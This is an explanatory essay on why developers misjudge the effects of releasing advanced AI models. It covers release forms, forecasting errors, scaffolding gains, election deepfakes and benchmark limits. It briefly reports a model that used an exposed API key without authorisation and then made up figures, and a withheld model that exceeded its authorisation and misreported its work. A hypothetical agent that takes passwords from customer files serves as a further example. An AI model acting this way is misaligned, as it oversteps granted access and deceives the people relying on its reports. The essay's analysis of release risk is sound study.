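# Errors in predicting the consequences of releasing advanced AI, and the safeguards against them

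## What a decision to release a model predicts

A company that builds an advanced AI model has to predict the effects of releasing it before deciding whether to let other people use it. The company tests the model, considers who is likely to use it, and judges whether the expected effects are acceptable. It can get this safety judgement wrong by releasing a model that does serious harm or by holding back one that would have done a lot of good.

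Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the team that built it, whether a few chosen partners or the public. The downstream effects of a release are everything that results from it, including misuse, accidents and slower changes in how people and institutions behave.

### How a model becomes a product

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn input text into output text. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. The model guesses, typically which word comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the guess is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer prepares the model for use by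 training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

Engineers then build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. An agent also needs scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps.

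Developers shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data and rewards, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. The result is more or less what they hoped for, and they often cannot trace why a particular input led to a particular output. Because they have no written design to check, they have to extrapolate from pre-release evaluations, meaning any tests meant to inform the decision to release.

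### Forms of release

A company's staff usually work with a model before any outsider sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, in which the company trains and tests models in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work, and from external deployment. Internal deployment comes before release in the strict sense, but it requires the same sort of prediction. The stakes can be high because a model used inside an AI company may be close to its most sensitive systems.

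The most cautious kind of release gives access only to selected partners. A public service lets anyone use the model through an app or an API, a connection through which other companies' software can send it requests. Some developers also let customers train the model further for their own purposes. In all these cases the model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten the filters or switch the model off.

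Publishing open weights gives that up. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. A hosting site can take down its copy, which will stop some casual users, but the developer cannot recall the copies that people already have. Open weights also have real benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that they help researchers who could never afford to train such a model, people adapting models to minority languages, and users who need to keep sensitive data on their own machines.

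A safety judgement has to be about a model *in a given form of release*, because a model that is acceptable as a monitored service may be unacceptable as a download. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, letting customers train an existing model or publishing its weights can require a new assessment.

### The chain of predictions

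A judgement about whether a model is safe to release depends on at least five predictions: what the model can do, what it will tend to do, who will use it and how, how everyone else will respond, and how much harm and good will result. The *Preparedness Framework* covers many of the same questions, starting with a measured capability, then moving to the ways someone might use it to cause a disaster, the safeguards, and the remaining risk.

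Suppose a company has built a coding agent called Lathe and wants to sell it to the public as an online service. A customer gives Lathe access to some software and describes a task in plain English. Lathe reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and submits its work for a programmer to approve.

The company built Lathe to find and fix bugs. Some bugs are security holes, and an agent that can find a hole in order to close it can probably find one in order to break in. Say that Lathe manages to break into 3 of 20 test systems. Whether that is its limit depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of, with better tools, better instructions and a version that does not refuse. OpenAI regards any one-off result of this kind as a lower bound, because people go on finding better ways to equip a model after its release. The company therefore has to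 predict what Lathe could do a year from now, with the tools of somebody more inventive than its own testers. (Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.)

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Suppose Lathe is halfway through a job and needs a password it does not have. It could stop and ask, or it could search the customer's files, find a password someone left there, and carry on. Because Lathe is able to do either, the company needs to predict the misbehaviour rate, the share of tasks in which it takes the unwanted course. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an incident of this kind that OpenAI discovered in May 2026. While answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, a model found an exposed API key, in effect a password for software, and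 used it without authorisation. It still failed to get the figures, and made some up.

Deciding to release a model also involves predicting who will use it and how. Lathe's developer pictures a professional who reads every change before approving it. Some customers will do that, but others will be students, or managers who cannot read code, and the professional may well stop reading closely after the first fifty changes turn out fine. A few customers will want to break into computer systems. OpenAI's framework lists three claims that could support a release despite such people: they cannot get the harmful help out of the model, monitoring will catch them before the damage grows too large, or only trustworthy people have access. Each claim is a prediction about how skilled and persistent some strangers will be.

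People who never use Lathe will also respond to it, and laboratory tests capture little of this. Security teams may patch their software faster, and attackers may study the patches to learn what was broken. Employers may decide they need fewer junior programmers, then find some years later that they lack people who can check Lathe's work. Rivals may rush to release their own agents. One company's release can also change the standard for another's. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided, among other conditions, that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI says publicly what it is doing.

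The last link is the comparison of expected benefit with expected harm. Suppose Lathe would save its customers $400 million worth of work in a year, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that someone uses it in an attack costing $20 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, and the release looks worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks like a mistake. The decision depends on a small probability, which is the kind of number that the earlier links leave most uncertain. Developers need not reason in dollars, and many people would not accept some harms for any amount of convenience, but developers still need some view of how large and how likely the effects are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law, includes both the scale and the probability of harm in its assessment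 of remaining risk. Neither of the two frameworks has a comparable procedure for estimating the benefits of a release.

A chain of predictions like this can fail even when each one seems fairly likely to be right. If the developer has a 90% chance of being right about each of the five predictions, and the errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance of being right about all five. Real errors are not independent, because one can lead to another. A company that underestimates how well Lathe can attack software, for example, will also misjudge which people will want it. Other errors do no damage, since good monitoring can make up for a mistaken belief about who the customers are.

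### False reassurance and false alarm

False reassurance is judging a dangerous release to be safe. The opposite error, judging a safe release to be dangerous, is a false alarm. Any developer that approves some releases and rejects others risks both errors, and for a given quality of evidence, a stricter standard reduces false reassurance but increases false alarms.

Wrongly releasing Lathe would leave much more evidence than wrongly withholding it. If the company releases Lathe and it helps burglars, there will be victims, server logs, news stories and probably a lawsuit. If the company wrongly withholds Lathe, the bugs the model would have fixed stay in the software, where they look like any other bugs, and programmers don't know how much time it would have saved them.

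In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within bounds and giving up too easily on difficult tasks. The new model gave up less easily than its predecessors, so withholding it meant losing something of value. Its release might have led to a string of break-ins, or it might have saved users a great deal of work and done little damage, and OpenAI gave up the most direct way of finding out when it withheld the model.

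This pattern has exceptions. A false alarm can come to light if a rival releases a very similar model and nothing bad happens, and false reassurance can stay hidden for decades when the harm is slow or thinly spread. *Risk Amplifiers*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), cites leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that made a hole in the ozone layer. NASA's software for mapping that layer ignored readings far from the expected values, which helped the hole go unnoticed. Still, the general pattern holds, so a developer's record of known mistakes will contain few of its false alarms, even if there were many.

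A bad outcome does not prove that the judgement was bad. Suppose that Lathe's developer had excellent evidence for the figure of 1 in 200, and the attack happened anyway. The prediction was still sound, because events with that probability do happen about one time in 200. A company that releases a model with a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe, believing the risk to be negligible, has made a serious mistake even if, as is likely, no catastrophe follows.

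Twenty releases without a disaster are only weak evidence that a developer's predictions are good. If each release carries a 1 in 200 risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding one in all twenty is about 90%. If the risk is ten times as high, at 1 in 20, the chance is still about 36%. Evidence of what the developer knew and expected at the time is more useful, but exists only if someone wrote it down. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

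### The Collingridge dilemma

A plan to release a model, watch what happens, and fix whatever goes wrong relies more on correction than on prediction. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the classic difficulty with this approach in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. While the technology is young, they can change it, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

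The book's example is the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now the effects are plain, but the car is very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that established technologies become hard to change because they are interdependent, so changing one means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in the technology's survival emerge and obstruct attempts to control it.

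Like the car, Lathe would become harder to change or withdraw as people came to depend on it. As long as it runs on the developer's computers, the company can alter it or switch it off in an afternoon, which was never possible with the car. But after two years some customers will have built their whole way of working on Lathe and let their reviewers go, so switching it off would itself do harm. If the company releases the weights openly, it loses even the technical control on the first day, long before anyone knows the effects.

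Collingridge thought that early prediction was hopeless and focused on making decisions easy to correct, so that people discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and can undo them at little cost. Widening access to a model in steps applies this idea. Croy objects that this cannot replace prediction altogether. Keeping decisions correctable takes money and time, and a developer needs some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be to decide how much to invest. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. Croy's objection seems right, but it weakens Collingridge's approach less than it might appear to because, as Croy also argues, people can foresee some effects of most technologies while there is still time to act. Lathe's developer cannot foresee every effect, but it can foresee that break-ins are a danger and pay for monitoring aimed at them. Genus and Stirling,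 in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of this work, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with Collingridge's other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people have made mistakes.

### Who decides

Management usually makes a developer's final decision on releasing a model, with advice from safety staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.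 By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

Other companies divide the work differently. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, requires a business unit leader to approve models in its second-highest risk class and an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve those in the highest. The companies designed all these arrangements themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

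## Why the effects of a release are hard to foresee

A developer can follow all these procedures and still misjudge what a release will do. New models have abilities that nobody expected, users find purposes that nobody planned for, and people keep improving a model long after its release. The public and its institutions respond in ways that developers cannot test beforehand, and effects too small to notice in one conversation add up over millions of them. For each of these five sources of error, somebody made a prediction early enough to compare with what happened, and some of these predictions overestimated the effects while others underestimated them.

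### Abilities that appear unexpectedly

Developers can predict quite accurately how good a larger model will be on average. They measure this with the loss, which is how badly a model guesses the next word across a huge and varied sample of text. When developers increase model size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that this regularity is misleading because developers can use it to predict that the next model will be better, which encourages them to invest, but not what the model will be able to do.

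Some abilities improve abruptly as models get larger, and arithmetic is a clear example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (also called weights). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right. Anyone who had plotted only the small versions' results would have seen a flat line and probably expected it to continue. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

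A model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of what the loss measures, so performance on it can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly.

Some of the abruptness comes from how people score tasks. Suppose that breaking into a computer system takes ten steps, and that Lathe, the imaginary coding agent, must get all ten right. If it has a 60% chance at each step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. When only the whole break-in is scored, steady progress on the steps looks like almost no progress followed by a sudden jump. A developer that measured the steps separately might predict the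 jump, but it would have to know which steps to measure for every harmful task it cared about.

A developer can release a model without knowing about one of its abilities because nobody thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use them for it, but larger models made more accurate predictions. The largest was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose. When the prompt included race, the largest model wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

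Experts who forecast AI progress have been surprised too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts in the field 8.6%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had also made public predictions on nearly the same question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%.

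Forecasters gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. The forecasters were also a little unlucky. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. If that summer's problems had been harder, the sceptics might have seemed right for another year.

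The forecasters who underestimated AI on the Olympiad also underestimated it on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world got, so general caution about technology does not explain their errors on AI. The four AI questions are related, so this may be one mistake counted four times, but underestimating AI progress is the mistake that matters to a developer deciding how far ahead to prepare.

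*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, another Forecasting Research Institute survey, was more closely related to release decisions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The experts' own estimates therefore implied a risk about five times as high as the 0.3% they had given.

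A test score is only the first link in the chain, though, and on the next link the experts erred the other way. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 to see whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what it would show. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices with only the internet to complete three core tasks in producing a virus, and 27% of those who also had AI. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest out, with a median guess of 40% for the AI group. (There were only 17 of them, so that comparison is noisy.)

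*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goals. Half could use the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Still, participants with AI tended to get further through the procedures. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

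People who thought hard about biological risk underestimated how well models would score and overestimated what novices could do with them. These errors partly cancel out, so someone who made both might have estimated the danger sensibly by accident. A developer can't rely on this, because correcting only the first error may make its final estimate worse.

### Uses nobody planned

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the misuse differed from what the company had expected. OpenAI had mainly prepared for political disinformation and, in the case of its programming model Codex, for malware. It had researched influence operations for years and had designed its rules and detection systems around such threats. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3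 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had never thought of some of these uses, and had thought of others but not expected them to be so common.

The mistaken forecast also led OpenAI to choose the wrong safeguard. It capped the amount of text GPT-3 could produce at once because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried relaxing the cap for a few customers, it found that output limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

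OpenAI could count only the misuse it noticed, and a spammer is probably easier to notice than a competent government propagandist. The record therefore does not show that influence operations were rare. It is better evidence that the other kinds of misuse were common, because OpenAI found them with systems built to look for something else.

Unplanned uses need not be malicious. AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players steered it onto any subject they liked, so a product that looked narrow gave them access to the whole model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give two later examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because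 the developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems not to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it. Both tests are obvious in hindsight, but developers are hard pressed to anticipate every such test because so many could turn out to be obvious in hindsight.

The benefits of a release are also hard to foresee. For instance, OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 to summarise large amounts of written feedback, which had previously been infeasible. A developer that withholds a model gives up some benefits it could not have predicted, and an estimate that counts only the planned uses will understate both the benefits and the harms. The unforeseen harms may be far larger than the unforeseen benefits, or the reverse, depending on the model.

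### Models that improve after release

Before releasing Lathe, its developer tests one combination of weights and surrounding software. After the release, customers, hobbyists and criminals will build other combinations, some of them more capable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much such changes improve a model's capabilities.

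Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of published techniques: giving a model tools, writing better prompts, adding scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning the model on better data. Because the original researchers had used different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model scores 60% with a technique, and the developer would have had to use five times as much computing power in training to reach 60% without it, the gain is 5. In general, the gain is *C′/C*, where *C* is the computing power used to train the model and *C′* is what the same score would have required without the technique.

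Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at mathematics and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A great many organisations can afford to improve a leading model even though very few can afford to train one.

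These gains are narrower than the comparison with extra training suggests. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its French, whereas five times the training improves most abilities at once. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's papers instead of running their own experiments, and they say they do not have high confidence in any individual figure.

A model's performance can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, revised a result it had published a week earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the leaderboard's standard scaffold on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the leaderboard's team that the model did far better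 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team got 78% with Claude Code, and 95% after correcting some grading errors. The model's weights were the same throughout. The previous model's results would not have predicted the improvement, since Opus 4.1 did almost 10 percentage points worse in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold.

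OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump on a set of puzzle games. The benchmark's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the earliest moves once the record grew long. Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so the jump came more from correcting a test that understated the model's ability than from inventing something after release. Either way, someone relying on the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do.

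Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models and found that, after allowing for cost and benchmark difficulty, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Some models also gained from a scaffold that made others worse. The data cover only a few scaffolds, many of which suited one benchmark in particular, so the comparison with models may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a developer cannot simply add a standard allowance for future improvements.

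A released model can even improve because someone else releases a better one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models built scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's own scaffold improved its performance, but scaffolds built by stronger models improved it substantially more. Part of the gain came from exploiting regularities in the benchmark and would not carry over to ordinary work. Even so, a developer that publishes open weights today has to guess how much next year's models will be able to improve the performance of those weights.

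Testing a model on its own would not show everything it can do after release, because some of its abilities depend on combining it with a scaffold, the software built around it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a scaffolded system without using the scaffold. Models the same size as the one in the system never matched its performance. The gap narrowed or closed when the models were larger, wrote out longer reasoning, or imitated systems with simpler scaffolds.

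Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, meaning that a developer introduces protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one it believes to be dangerous. If Lathe's developer would worry once the model could break into 10 of the 20 test systems, it might act at 5. Good elicitation before release reduces the buffer needed, but testers cannot try tools that do not exist yet. The right size for the buffer depends on how much other people will improve the model, which nobody knows. A small buffer risks false reassurance, and a very large one would lead the developer to treat harmless models as dangerous.

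### How people and institutions respond

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI fakes to do serious damage. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people voted (Tech Policy Press, *The AI Election Panic*). In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content (cited in Simon and Altay, 2025, *Don't Panic (Yet)*).

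The fear that AI fakes would change election results was plausible. If AI made convincing fakes cheap, there would be many more of them, voters would believe false things, and some elections would go the wrong way. The first step was correct. The best-known fake of the 2024 American campaign was a phone message in President Biden's voice telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, it took a New Orleans street magician 20 minutes to make and cost $1.

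The later steps mostly failed. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down speeches and misleading cuts, were also much more common, and one American project recorded seven times as many of them as AI fakes.

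The main obstacles to fakes influencing people were human, although the forecasts had treated supply as the obstacle. A fake has to reach people, and AI does not make it easier to get their attention. The people most willing to believe a fake usually agree with it already. Simon and Altay point out that even expensive, professional persuasion does little. Political campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle, yet a review of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections at zero.

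*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side. This was not what journalists and fact-checkers had expected. The paper attributes the restraint to the legal and reputational risks of deception. The consultant who commissioned the Biden message, for example, faced 13 felony charges and a $6 million fine from the American telecoms regulator, which already had rules against such calls.

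Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that there would be no flood of AI misinformation, and Simon and Altay had also been sceptical, so both pairs were assessing their own earlier views. But others reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

The data on AI's use in elections are still poor. A database of known cases leaves out undetected fakes, and news coverage concentrated on national politicians. Researchers who wanted a fuller picture, including local races, had to start collecting campaign material themselves, as Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* explains. One mild year is also a weak guide to later ones, and Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking it for stability.

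The warnings may have prevented the harm. Google and OpenAI, for instance, stopped their chatbots from answering election questions towards the end of the American campaign. A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards, and we can't be sure which it was because we can't observe the same year without the warning.

But precautions by two companies are unlikely to be the main explanation. People who wanted to deceive voters could have used other AI tools, and most of those who did deceive voters did not use AI.

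The popular forecasts also mostly missed that fear of the technology would give people a new reason to reject true information. After months of warnings about fakes, a claim spread online that genuine photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were AI-generated (Atlantic Council, 2024), even though thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures.

Whether the election warnings were a false alarm depends on the release, because the forecasts were wrong about one harm and a safety judgement has to cover all of them. Worries about misinformation have influenced release decisions, including OpenAI's choice to hold back its largest GPT-2 model in 2019. A developer that withheld a text model in 2023 purely to protect the next year's elections would probably have made a mistake. Withholding a tool that generates images or voices would be easier to justify, because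 people also use such tools for financial scams and to make sexual images of people who never consented.

### Small effects across many users

Suppose Lathe introduces a security hole that the customer's reviewers miss in one task out of 10,000. Hardly any customer would notice, and most would still be better off with Lathe than without it. But at two million tasks a day, Lathe would add 200 holes a day to the world's software. Because the holes would all come from the same model, they might resemble one another, and an attacker who learned to recognise one could search for the rest.

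Some cumulative harms involve no errors. OpenAI's 2022 review gives the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit its users but harm the information ecosystem as a whole. The harm comes from the quantity of articles, each of which may be harmless, so a developer could inspect any number of individual outputs without finding it.

Automated systems can also affect one another. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and high-frequency trading programs seem to have played a part. Testing one program alone would not have revealed what many would do together. Good effects can accumulate too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a sign that AI was finding them in large numbers. Each disclosure lets someone fix a flaw, but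 disclosures may arrive faster than maintainers can write the fixes.

Predictions about cumulative effects are hard to score because they tend to be vague. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its models' impact on jobs might already be significant and would grow, and it gave copywriting as an example of work that was changing. It admitted that it did not understand the net effect and that its internal studies of social impact had often left it with more questions than answers. Three years later, Narayanan and Kapoor reported substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, but in few other occupations. They also cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though the technology accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. OpenAI was right about the direction, but it had given no figure that anyone could check.

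### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more general conclusion from gaps like the one between the 40% of adults who use AI and the few per cent of working hours in which they use it. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, possibly transformative but slow to take effect. Companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. American factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, the effects of AI depend much more on how fast people adopt it than on how fast it is invented, and society usually has time to notice problems and respond. For example, after the Flash Crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices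 move too fast.

The argument also implies that nobody can establish whether a model is safe without looking at where people use it. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alerts. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Lathe might likewise be safe at a bank where three engineers check every change but unsafe at a small charity where nobody checks them.

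Critics reply that waiting for clear warning is a poor plan because some harms will come first. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the world may not recognise dangerously capable AI until it is too late to act. It cites past surprises as evidence. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023.

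This record does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI methods may improve suddenly and deny only that the economy will change as suddenly. The disagreement depends on whether a given harm requires wide adoption. A hospital needs a tool that works nearly every time, trained staff and often a regulator's permission. A burglar using Lathe needs it to work only once, and can try again after 19 failures. One capable group might be enough to start an epidemic deliberately. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not protect against either harm, and an irreversible harm would not allow the kind of recovery that followed the Flash Crash.

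Preparation can still help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biological risk, the median expert put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. But laws and screening systems have to spread through institutions too, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives little reason to expect that to happen quickly.

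## How favourable evidence leads to overconfidence

A developer that knows its prediction is unreliable can add safeguards, give the model to fewer people, or delay the release. It is much less likely to take these precautions when the model has just passed all its tests. But a model can pass every test and still do serious harm, because test results support a release only if several assumptions about the tests hold. A developer that forgets it is making these assumptions will be more confident than its evidence justifies.

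### The premises behind a safety judgement

Suppose Lathe passes all 40 of its developer's safety tests. To conclude that Lathe is safe to release, the company needs an argument with roughly four premises:

1. The tests cover the serious dangers.
2. Each test measures what it is supposed to measure.
3. Lathe will behave in use as it behaved in the tests.
4. Nothing else important is missing.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept that the release is safe. (A developer that writes out such an argument in full, with evidence for each step, has made a safety case.) But none of the premises is a test result, and any of them can be false even when the test results look perfect.

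Testers mostly look for dangers they already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 81% tested only for known types of harm that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 benchmarks searched for new ways of triggering known harms, such as by automatically rewriting a prompt until some version got past the model's safeguards. Only 34% came with an explicit statement of their blind spots. A company can write its own extra tests, but these will also be limited to dangers its staff have thought of.

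A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful things. If the scores reflected a single tendency to refuse such requests, one number per AI model should be enough to predict which prompts it refuses. Across 81 models and 398 prompts, three numbers gave clearly better predictions: one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A quarter of the prompts concern copyright, so a model could get a respectable score by reliably refusing to reproduce song lyrics, even if it refused requests for malware less reliably. On three related tests, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, so a high score on those tests does little to distinguish one model from another.

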